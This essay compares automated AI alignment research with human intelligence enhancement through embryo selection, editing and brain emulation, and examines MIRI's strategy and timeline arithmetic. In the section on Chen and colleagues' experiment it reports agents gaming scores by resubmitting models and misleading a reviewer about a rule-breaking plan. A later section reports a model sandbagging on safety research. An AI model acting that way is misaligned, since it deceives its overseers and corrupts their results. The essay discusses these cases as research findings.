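Some of the strongest evidence that AI can do useful alignment research came out in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten known faults in open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), power seeking, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Jan Hendrik Kirchner had earlier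 worked on OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment.

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before any results came in. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read one another's results and build on them. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use any test data.

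If the untrained model scores *b* on a safety benchmark where the maximum is 1, and the trained model scores *x*, the method has closed

(*x* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

of the gap. Each fault had three to five such benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean, which is the product of the *k* fractions raised to the power 1/*k*. A method that closes 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third has an ordinary average of 40 percent but a geometric mean of zero. The agents therefore gained nothing by fixing a fault in one setting and leaving it untouched in another.

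The agents made progress on all ten faults. The improvement carried over to a benchmark they had no information about, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost every case it also held up in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. The models largely kept their general ability in mathematics, factual knowledge and following instructions, though Chen and colleagues didn't test other abilities.

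They also asked 28 human researchers for ideas, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They proposed ideas for seven faults. On all seven, the agents' best method did better than the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human.

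The comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues admit. The humans couldn't see how their idea had done and try again, whereas the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The arithmetic is the same as for embryo selection. If 150 equally good methods get noisy scores, the top score will on average be more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The success on the unseen benchmark shows that the gains weren't all luck, but the agents may just be able to try far more ideas than people, rather than having better ones.

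In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the humans' ideas and 30 from ideas the agents chose themselves, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that on problems like these, an experienced researcher adds little by choosing where to start. It doesn't mean that human ideas are worthless, because the agents in both groups had read the same human literature.

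Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, which one of them called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the cheating made it into the reported results, but Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

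The experiment closest to the plan for a chain of agents used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65 percent on an automated safety audit. The finished Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training. The result is impressive, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score.

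Trying 150 variations on a training method, as the agents did, is useful, and much of current alignment research consists of similar work. But advocates of enhancement always wanted people like von Neumann for the parts of the problem where people don't know what to measure.

### Choosing what to work on

frmsaul distinguishes "number-go-up tasks", where anybody can check a numerical result, from the rest of safety research. Developers can hand over the first kind even to AIs they don't trust. Somebody still has to decide which numbers are worth raising, and whether a technique that works today will work on smarter models.

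*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this kind of judgement by measuring how well models can tell good proposals for safety research from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each set from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident after the discussion and the scores were at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 percent.

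With only 92 pairs, even that is barely better than guessing. The standard deviation for someone flipping a coin is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points,

so a coin would score between about 40 and 60 percent nineteen times out of twenty. Almost all the other models were within that range. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of working as an agent, so skill at that kind of work may not bring good judgement about research with it.

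The humans also struggled at first, agreeing only 53 percent of the time before they talked to each other. After discussion, their agreement rose to 68 percent for confident judgements, before Baig and colleagues removed the close calls. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the models had no chance to discuss anything. One of the researchers replied that the models could already think at length before answering, but conceded that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the humans had spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and thought that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion.

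The labels are also only the researchers' opinions. A model whose answers differed from theirs because its answers were better would get a low score, and the test couldn't distinguish it from a model that was guessing. This probably doesn't explain the near-chance results of current models, since a model with real insight should still agree with experts on many easy cases. But a test like this could hardly identify the superhuman researcher that people hope for.

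*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by comparing AI research proposals with the papers scientists published in 2026. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. The models chose the same topics and general methods as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approach. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals lower than the human papers, slightly for presentation and most of all for their chance of success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so the models don't seem to have found good ideas that the researchers missed.

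Research on capabilities may be easier to automate than research on safety. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can measure capabilities directly, but can't release a dangerous AI to see whether it misbehaves. According to frmsaul, benchmarks already exist for AI's ability to speed up AI development, while safety research has only a few for particular tasks. If this difference lasts, automation could raise the capability frontier *C* faster than the safety range *S*, but the plan requires *S* to rise faster.

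### Errors that nobody catches

Bowkis and colleagues worry that automated research could fail even if every agent is honest and the developers check its work. They call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, are easy to supervise. Others, such as deciding what a test on current models shows about future ones, are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. An agent trained on human approval will learn to avoid the mistakes that people notice, so the mistakes it still makes will be ones that people miss.

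Another hard task is adding up the evidence. Suppose that developers start with even odds that the next agent is scheming, and that ten papers each report something twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become

2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 to 1,

a risk of about 0.1 percent. Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models form their personality, and that there is still a 20 percent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers therefore show nothing. The risk is then about

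0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%,

or a hundred times as much, without a mistake in any single paper. (The numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues use a similar case of ten papers with a shared assumption.)

AI researchers are particularly likely to share assumptions because they're copies of the same model. In a small example from Anthropic's experiment, 98 percent of the methods the agents proposed against sycophancy involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an idea the literature already favoured. Enhanced people could have the same problem. A thousand clones of one brilliant donor, or a thousand copies of one emulation, would probably share some blind spots, though a thousand children from different families would share fewer.

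Scientists can usually correct their errors by trying again, as physicists did when they abandoned the idea of an ether that carried light after experiments failed to find it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI developers may not get that chance, because they could discover that a safety assessment was overconfident by releasing a misaligned AI. The researchers want agents that do fuzzy work well the first time. One approach is to train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, and another is to break hard questions into pieces that people can judge. Neither approach yet has a good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

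Bowkis and colleagues deliberately left out sabotage, but something similar has already happened. According to frmsaul, OpenAI revealed in 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had been "sandbagging" on safety research tasks, doing worse work than it could. That alone doesn't show that the model had a goal of taking over. It is still a problem for a plan that relies on models to do safety research, because a model that is holding back can look just like one that is bad at the work. frmsaul wants the field to build a large benchmark of safety research tasks, which might help developers notice when a new model does surprisingly badly.

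### MIRI turns to smarter people

MIRI had its own plan for getting help from AI until a few years ago. In 2017, it hoped somebody could build a limited AGI and use it for a single engineering task that would end the immediate danger. Yudkowsky said he would accept such an AGI if it had less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people.

MIRI gave this up in 2023. GPT-4 was better than some MIRI researchers had expected, they had lost most of their remaining hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public was more willing to listen than they had thought. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI its main aim and ranked policy and communication above research. According to a footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity isn't yet clever enough to be trying to solve alignment.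 They think that after a halt, people should instead enhance themselves, for example by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

This reverses Yudkowsky's firmest conclusion from 2006, that nobody should leave Friendly AI to augmented humans in the hope that they would do it better. He argued then that waiting could be fatal if AI arrived first. That is still true, and his timelines are now shorter, so waiting makes sense only if somebody stops AI from arriving in the meantime.

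Another footnote credits Soares with a more practical reason for preferring enhancement. After a halt, officials would have to decide when AI development could safely continue, which they might find very hard. If researchers worked on emulation or enhancement instead of building AGI from scratch, the risks would be much lower and success would be easier to recognise. He is probably right about enhancement itself, since it's fairly easy to test whether somebody has become better at mathematics. But if the enhanced people later said they had solved alignment, ordinary officials would still have to evaluate an argument they couldn't follow.

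Not everyone at MIRI agreed about how hopeless unaided research was. A commenter on the update thought that unenhanced people might solve the problem within ten years. By the commenter's count, only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and many of them shared a background. The commenter again used the ether as an example. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the ideas needed for special relativity but were too attached to the old concepts of space and time to reach it, and then Einstein did so quite suddenly. On this view, the field needs more people who think differently, not necessarily people with higher IQs. Enhancement might provide some, but so might hiring from other subjects.

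Another commenter feared that MIRI would lose credibility if it kept insisting that alignment was hard while the next few years brought progress, or something most people couldn't distinguish from progress. Anthropic's August 2026 results are a good example. They don't contradict MIRI, which never said it was impossible to make a small model less sycophantic, but a politician might reasonably ask why AI development needs to stop when AI systems have begun to fix themselves.

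Yudkowsky and Soares brought the case for a halt to general readers in 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online companion calls for human augmentation, which humanity could pursue during the halt.

### Wei Dai and the Berkeley Genomics Project

Wei Dai still holds a version of his old view. In 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, described Wei Dai's plan A as a pause in AI development combined with human intelligence enhancement. Like the delay Wei Dai proposed in 2011, the pause is meant to give a new generation time to grow up.

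When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked him for a plan B in case there was no pause, he said he would want good strategic advice from AI, because he thinks humans are so bad at strategy. He suggested that someone with a billion dollars to spend on AI labour just before superintelligence might start by asking the AI what to ask it. He also suggested that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy much more than science, because neither has to wait for experiments. But the lack of experiments also makes the advice hard to trust, since there is little to show that an answer is wrong. He acknowledged that people would have to work out how far to believe the AI, and that the decision makers who most needed its advice might not think to ask for it.

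Benson-Tilsen's Berkeley Genomics Project is one of the few organisations working on enhancement for the sake of AI safety. It aims to speed up reprogenetics and to make the technology safe, effective and widely available. On AI, it argues that humanity lacks good ideas, that good ideas depend largely on brainpower, and that reprogenetics is the most feasible way to get more brainpower. It also expects the technology to prevent a lot of disease, a benefit that would matter even if AI made the rest of the argument irrelevant.

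The project concentrates on technologies that are a few steps further off, and leaves DNA sequencing, gene editing and embryo testing to the universities and companies that already do them, because it has no means of doing them better. Much of its work is building a field by writing, planning and bringing researchers together. It had been doing this for about a year when it publicly appealed for donations. Donors had already given enough to keep it running, and it was looking for more money and for volunteers who could help with tax returns, regulations and biology. It has no large laboratory and is extremely small beside the research groups at OpenAI or Anthropic.

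### Why the halt has to come first

AI researchers would need much less help from coordination than enhanced humans would. If a company had 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each as productive as one person, a six-month pause would give it 5,000 researcher-years of safety work, provided that experiments didn't hold the copies up. A two-week pause would give it nearly 400. More capable AI researchers would get more done in a short delay, so a developer with a small lead over its rivals could make good use of that lead without their cooperation.

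Enhancement gets nothing from a short pause. In the notation used earlier, AI would overtake the safety range in year *A*, and enhanced researchers would begin useful work in year *E*. If they then need *W* years to solve alignment, a halt has to delay *A* by at least

*D* = *E* + *W* − *A*

years. MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, and their median forecast for AGI was nine years away, or about 2032. If enhanced researchers take two decades to grow up and train, and another ten years to do the work, a programme that selected its first embryos in 2024 would finish in about 2054. The halt would then have to last some 22 years. One that collapsed after ten would have bought no help at all from enhanced people, though ordinary researchers could have used the time.

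During those 22 years the United States would hold five or six presidential elections. Each new government would have to renew its support for the halt while computers got cheaper and the benefits of breaking the agreement grew. Faster methods, such as emulation or enhancement of adults, would shorten the wait if they worked. Existing AI systems might also shorten it, since a halt on more capable models wouldn't necessarily stop biologists from using current ones.

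MIRI says in its update that such policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knows of looks worse. People who think automated alignment research has a reasonable chance will find that a strange reason to stop it, while those who expect it to produce confident mistakes will see any further progress in AI as a loss of time.

The Berkeley Genomics Project thinks there is "a quite substantial chance" that there will be enough time for its work even without a treaty. Benson-Tilsen estimates that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI arrives within fifteen years, so someone who donates in 2026 and doesn't expect a halt is betting that AGI won't come before about 2041.

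## Could enhancement arrive in time?

If couples had begun selecting embryos in 2011, when Wei Dai proposed it, their children would be about 14 now, and even exceptionally able ones would not start doing alignment research until the 2030s. The selection probably wouldn't have produced exceptional children anyway, because nobody in 2011 could predict intelligence from DNA well enough to choose between siblings. Any form of enhancement first needs a method that works, and methods that start with an embryo also need time for the child to grow up.

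### Choosing between embryos

Companies now sell the kind of embryo selection that Shulman and Bostrom could only model. According to D'Agostino's *Optimized Offspring* (2026), the first commercial test that ranks embryos by polygenic score came out in 2019. Orchid Health charges $2,500 per embryo, on top of an IVF cycle that starts at about $15,000, so screening ten embryos costs around $40,000. A rival, Nucleus Genomics, advertises with a sample report that lists a future child's height, eye colour and "IQ: +2 points".

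Whether parents get those points depends on how well a score predicts differences between siblings. A score can predict ability among strangers partly because it tracks the kind of home they grew up in, but a couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home. The strongest published score comes from a company that keeps its exact method secret, so outsiders can't rebuild it. The company's researchers tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings whose data they had not used to build it. In the population, the score explained 16 percent of the differences on a short reasoning test, while earlier scores had explained at most 10 percent. People one standard deviation higher on the score did 0.41 standard deviations better on the test. Between siblings the figure was 0.36, so most of the effect holds within families. The test takes only a few minutes and measures ability imprecisely, and correcting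 for that raises the sibling figure to about 0.45.

Applying the embryo selection formula to the sibling figures gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points in predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, or 4.8 with the correction. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then gain about 6 or 7 points respectively, before allowing for embryos that never become a child.

To allow for those losses, suppose a couple has five embryos, each with a 40 percent chance of leading to a birth, and tries them from highest score to lowest until one succeeds. On average, the five scores lie 1.16, 0.50, 0, −0.50 and −1.16 standard deviations from the couple's mean. Weighting each score by the chance that its embryo is the one born gives an average of 0.52. With the corrected figure, the expected gain is about 2.5 points, less than half of the 5.5 that the best of five would give. The developers of *PEStimate*,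 an online calculator for disease risk, found the same kind of error in earlier models, which had assumed that the chosen embryo would be born.

The score also works less well for people whose ancestors came from outside Europe. Among American children, its effect was a third smaller in African Americans and about 40 percent smaller in East Asian Americans, though the East Asian American group was small. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that polygenic screening is unproven and that clinics should not use it yet. A critique called *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that selection can have only a limited effect on any continuous trait, such as intelligence, because siblings don't differ enough.

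The genetics has improved a lot since 2014, but the realistic gain is still a few IQ points, far less than Wei Dai's plan requires.

### Editing embryos

Editing could in principle give an embryo genetic variants that neither parent carries. Ordinary CRISPR editing cuts both strands of the DNA, and early human embryos repair these cuts badly. In earlier experiments, up to half of the cells had chromosome errors afterward. A base editor nicks only one strand and chemically converts a single letter of the genetic code into another.

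*Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) describes the results of using base editors on one-cell human embryos. The team targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and two genes for fetal haemoglobin because other researchers had already studied how to edit them.

When the researchers injected the editor as a protein, 61 percent of the cells they tested had the intended change in both copies of PCSK9, 23 percent in one copy, and 16 percent had no change. About a third of the embryos developed normally for several days. When they injected RNA instructions for making the editor instead, none of 19 embryos got beyond the first few cell divisions. The chromosomes carrying the target genes were intact in all 117 base-edited cells they checked. In 23 cells treated with ordinary CRISPR, they found about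 two dozen breaks at the same sites.

This is a big improvement in safety, but two problems remain. First, seven of the nine embryos that the researchers could check properly were mosaics, meaning that their cells didn't all carry the same edits. Clinics test an embryo by taking cells from the part that becomes the placenta, so they could approve a mosaic embryo whose future body had different DNA from the cells tested. Second, the editor made unintended edits. The short RNA guide that steers it to the haemoglobin genes also led it to 11 of the 14 other sites examined, and at the worst of these it changed about 37 percent of the DNA. The PCSK9 guide led to detectable edits at only one unintended site, at a rate below 1 percent. Jerabek and colleagues conclude that clinical use "remains premature".

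Intelligence would take many more edits. If each edit added 0.2 IQ points (an invented figure), a gain of 30 points would take 150 edits. If one guide in ten were as imprecise as the haemoglobin guide, 15 of the 150 would each put about 11 other sites at risk, or about 165 in total. Missing some of the intended edits would matter less, because the child would still get part of the gain. Geneticists would also have to know which variants cause differences in ability, whereas a score for choosing embryos can use any nearby variant that is usually inherited with the causal one.

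The work is still moving quickly. A team at the University of Cambridge has also used base editing in human embryos to study what the gene NANOG does in early development. "The cat's out of the bag," Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, San Diego, said in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. But Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, expects editing many sites at once may be "quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

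### Growing eggs and sperm

Anomaly gives priority to in vitro gametogenesis, making eggs or sperm from stem cells, which would remove the limit on the number of embryos. More embryos alone would not be enough, because with the best current score, choosing from a hundred would gain about 12 points and choosing from a thousand about 15. Iterated selection would gain much more, but it depends on turning an embryo's cells into eggs and sperm.

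Researchers in Japan did this with mice and reported healthy pups in 2016. Human cells have proved harder. In 2025 a team in Oregon tried another way, putting the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg and making it discard half of its chromosomes. They fertilised 82 eggs made this way. About 9 percent grew for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method also needs a donated egg each time.

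Benson-Tilsen thinks that existing genetic data are good enough to make a child likely to have a world-class intellect, and that stem cell biology is the missing part. He expects people who don't care about AI to pay for much of its development because they want the technology for other reasons. As he explains in the comments on his *FAQ*, eggs grown from a small tissue sample would spare women the hormones and surgery of egg retrieval. They would also let older women, women who have had cancer treatment and same-sex couples have genetic children. Nearly all the same technology could be used to prevent disease. These uses make it likely that somebody will eventually develop lab-grown eggs, but not necessarily soon enough.

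### Brain interfaces

The first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, in January 2024, used its 1,024 electrodes to control a cursor at about 8 bits per second, well below the 100 that Vinge had in mind in 1993. In 2023 a Stanford team turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. Both devices restored abilities that people had lost, but nobody has shown that an implant can make a healthy person a better scientist. It isn't obvious why a faster connection would, since healthy people can already read much faster than they can understand difficult mathematics.

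An implant that took part in thinking would need to reach far more neurons. Benson-Tilsen guesses that this would take several tenfold increases in the number of electrodes, and that each could take several years. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that scientists' capacity to record from neurons, measured by both the number of cells and the speed, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. Most of that work was on animals. At the same pace, going from a thousand electrodes to a million would take about 25 years.

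### Emulation

Maps of a brain's wiring, called connectomes, have improved enormously since the roadmap of 2008, when only a worm had a complete one.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in full detail |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | The whole nervous system, about ten times |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | The whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
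| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain, mostly unchecked |

The newest of these is a complete map of the male fruit fly brain, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced in September 2026 as the largest brain map to date. The map took ten years to make and contains 125 million connections, according to BriefTea's *Google maps fruit fly brain after ten-year project*. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

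Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per neuron at $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The mouse figure fits an estimate by E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping methods, that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion for a map made with electron microscopes.

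New methods may make brain mapping far cheaper. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a researcher who had thought emulation absurd explains why he changed his mind after working on it for a year. He now thinks a full map of a mouse brain is possible in about five years for $100 million. Technicians would swell the brain to twenty times its normal size so that ordinary light microscopes could see the connections, and label neurons with protein "barcodes" so that software could match up their fragments. The $100 million works out at about $1.40 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost $120 billion, but the real cost would probably be higher because human neurons are larger.

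Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, which a single modern chip can manage, and one or two terabytes of memory, which is more than one chip has. Scaled up by number of neurons, a human brain simulation would need the memory of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 such chips, and AI companies own many times that number.

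The bigger difficulty, as in 2008, is that a wiring map doesn't show how the neurons behave. Researchers could fill this gap by recording an animal's brain activity before mapping its brain, but no one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain in young zebrafish and half of the neurons in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent such recordings of whole mammal brains for the foreseeable future. They want to learn how structure determines function in small animals and then apply the rules to large ones. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

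In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, and its chief executive announced the result as an upload. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) put the model's accuracy at 91 percent and said it had only four ingredients: the map of connections, their strengths estimated from the number of synapses, which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and a very simple rule for when a neuron fires. None of these would let the fly learn, and an emulated researcher who couldn't learn would be useless. Eon calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress" in its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

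Carboncopies, which promotes emulation, objected that such announcements bypass scientific standards and asked for agreed tests of success. Two weeks later, other researchers made a worm's connectome control the same kind of virtual fly, as The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports. If a worm's connectome can move a fly's body, the body's movement is weak evidence that an emulated fly brain is working properly. Eon still plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. An emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense seems very unlikely by then, since nobody has yet mapped more than a fraction of 1 percent of a mouse's brain.

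### Ten years sooner

None of these methods can produce much better researchers today. Benson-Tilsen accepts this, but argues from basic probability that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even for someone who expects AGI quite soon.

Let *h* be the chance that AGI arrives in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it stays away for *t* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>. Now imagine that enhanced people would make the world safe in year 50, and that work done today brings this forward to year 40. The work prevents a catastrophe only if AGI would have arrived in the ten years between, which has a probability of

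(1 − *h*)<sup>40</sup> − (1 − *h*)<sup>50</sup>.

Year 40 would allow about twenty years to finish the technology and another twenty for the children to grow up and learn the field. Benson-Tilsen gives the results for yearly chances of 5 and 10 percent.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Even chance of AGI within | No AGI by year 40 | No AGI by year 50 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 31 years | 41% | 33% | 8.2 |
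| 5% | 14 years | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.013% | 0.001% | 0.01 |

Benson-Tilsen's calculations are correct. The gain is largest at about 2.2 percent a year. It shrinks below that rate because enhancement would probably arrive in time anyway. It also falls very quickly as timelines get shorter, and is almost zero at 20 percent a year. Benson-Tilsen calls 10 percent "extremely aggressive", though the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect much faster progress than that.

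The calculation assumes that the yearly chance never changes, and here the assumption counts against him. Someone might think there is an 80 percent chance that current methods lead to AGI, with a 20 percent chance of it arriving each year, and a 20 percent chance that they don't, with a 2 percent chance each year. The average chance for the first year is 16.4 percent. If it stayed there forever, the gain would be only 0.06 points. But if current methods don't lead to AGI, the gain is 8.2 points. Weighted by the 20 percent chance of that case, this adds 1.6 points to the expected gain, about 25 times as much. Someone can therefore be fairly sure AGI is close and still have a reason to work on enhancement, as long as they aren't sure that the rapid progress will continue.

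He also overstates the gain by assuming that the rescue always works, that AGI is always a catastrophe without it, and that the work gains a full ten years. At a yearly chance of 5 percent, a programme that gained two years would be worth 0.8 percentage points. If enhancement had an even chance of working and AGI a 30 percent chance of being catastrophic, that would fall to about 0.12 points, a fortieth of the original figure. A 0.12 percent chance of saving eight billion people is still worth about ten million lives on average. It would be hard to call that a waste of money, but it doesn't show that the money would achieve more on enhancement than on alignment or policy.

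A reader of the *FAQ* thought parents might cause a further delay by putting off having children while they waited for better enhancement. Benson-Tilsen replied that the delay would last only while the technology was improving fast, and that most people want children for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

Another reader thought there might be more time than the date of AGI suggests. In this scenario, AI systems start building their own successors after about 2031, but each step requires training a new model, so the systems may take many years to discover how to improve quickly. Humans might even discover this first. Benson-Tilsen called this "a weird middle ground" and wasn't convinced. Even if it happened, enhanced children would have to compete with AI systems that could already do most research.

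### What a pause would change

A pause changes these figures more than any plausible improvement in the technology. If a pause starts now and stops all progress for *P* years, the gain becomes

(1 − *h*)<sup>40 − *P*</sup> − (1 − *h*)<sup>50 − *P*</sup>

for any pause of up to 40 years. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Length of pause | *h* = 5% | *h* = 10% | *h* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
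| None | 5.2 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 20 years | 14.4 | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| 30 years | 24.0 | 22.7 | 9.6 |
| 40 years | 40.1 | 65.1 | 89.3 |

With a long enough pause, the order reverses. If AGI would follow soon after the pause ended, having enhancement ready by then matters a great deal. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI at 20 percent a year but sees a one in ten chance of a 40-year pause. They should estimate that finishing enhancement in year 40 instead of year 50 raises the chance of having it before AGI by about 9 percentage points, nearly all of it from the case where the pause happens. If the pause lasted beyond year 50, finishing ten years early would make no difference to the risk from AI.

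Real pauses can also collapse. If each year brought a 2 percent chance that the agreement failed and somebody immediately built AGI, the gain would be about 8 points. That is far less than 89, but it no longer depends on how close AGI was before the pause.

Benson-Tilsen considers a ban on AGI research a top priority. He compares a pause without a longer-term plan to bailing out a boat without mending the hull. He also says that getting enhancement a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year, which follows from the formula because both changes reduce the exponents by one. But this holds only if enhancement is the only solution, because a longer pause would also help everyone working on alignment, and faster embryo research would not.

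### Could adults be faster?

Enhancing people who have already grown up could save twenty years. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would be better if it worked, and he would probably leave reprogenetics to join a project to enhance adults on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such a project, he expects adult methods to take decades too.

His main reason is the lack of data. Billions of people already carry different combinations of genes, so geneticists can find out which variants go with higher intelligence without enhancing anybody. A researcher with a new brain treatment has to give it to a volunteer, wait perhaps a year and then test them to get a single result. Even that result is hard to interpret, because volunteers get better at intelligence tests with practice. Animal studies can show whether the treatment is safe, but not whether it would make a human better at mathematics.

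Adult brains are also harder to change. They have lost many of the connections and much of the flexibility of childhood, and the skull and blood-brain barrier keep out most drugs, cells and electrodes. A gene that acts from conception does so during development, which corrects many small disturbances, but no such process protects an adult from the side effects of a new treatment. Benson-Tilsen also sees no large market to pay for the research, whereas millions of parents already use IVF.

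The claim about data is weaker than it looks. A reader objected that the data measure small effects of individual variants among ordinary people, and that combining hundreds of variants might have side effects that take decades to appear. Benson-Tilsen himself thinks parents shouldn't push any trait too far, for safety's sake. If regulators insisted on watching the first modestly enhanced children grow up before allowing stronger enhancement, reprogenetics would have to wait for two generations of children to grow up instead of one.

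Supporters of adult methods can point out that adults can consent, and that noisy results after a year are better than results after twenty. A 2023 LessWrong proposal was to send gene editors into the brain cells of living adults. A project could also start with people who are already good alignment researchers, and a method too unpleasant or expensive for most people might still be worthwhile for a few hundred volunteers. But nobody has shown that changing genes linked to intelligence would make an adult much smarter, as many of those genes may have their effect while the brain is growing.

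Whether a fast but unlikely method is worth pursuing depends on how soon AGI is likely to arrive. If a method for enhancing adults would arrive ten years before reprogenetics, it is the better choice as long as it is at least (1 − *h*)<sup>10</sup> times as likely to work, where *h* is the yearly chance of AGI. If *h* is 5 percent, the adult method needs to be at least 60 percent as likely to work as reprogenetics. This threshold falls to 35 percent if *h* is 10 percent, and to 11 percent if *h* is 20 percent. So the usual objection to reprogenetics, that AGI is coming too soon, is a good reason to look for fast methods even if they are unlikely to work. During a reliable pause, speed would matter much less, and the more dependable method would be the better choice.

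Emulation also avoids the wait for children to grow up. Its defenders can cite the fall in mapping costs, much of which came from AI that traces neurons automatically and should keep improving. Between the worm map and the zebrafish map, the cost per neuron halved about every five and a half years. Starting from the hoped-for $1.40 per neuron, the same rate would bring the cost of a human map down to $10 billion in about twenty years. AI might speed that up, but an emulation requires more than a map, and the AI would also be getting closer to AGI.

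Benson-Tilsen expects emulation to take longer than reprogenetics. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. It roughly estimates that a $100 million investment would reduce existential risk at a rate of 0.3 basis points per billion dollars, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. Nearly all of that small benefit comes from a scenario in which a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature.

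## Would smarter people have lowered the risk?

All these calculations assume that enhanced people would reduce the risk from AI once they arrived. If a thousand trained adult researchers as able as von Neumann had appeared in 2014, nobody could have told them what to work on, and many might have gone to DeepMind.

### The same outcome, sooner

In 2025 Wei Dai wrote a post arguing that MIRI's old plan to build a Friendly AI was a bad one even given what people knew at the time. A commenter defended the plan and criticized Wei Dai's alternative, describing the reply as about 75 percent honest opinion and 25 percent devil's advocate. The commenter pointed out that most of the world's existing geniuses don't work on making AI safe and, if anything, have done more to bring unfriendly AI closer. The commenter therefore thought the simplest prediction was that more geniuses would speed up all research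 and humanity would reach the same outcome, probably a disaster, sooner.

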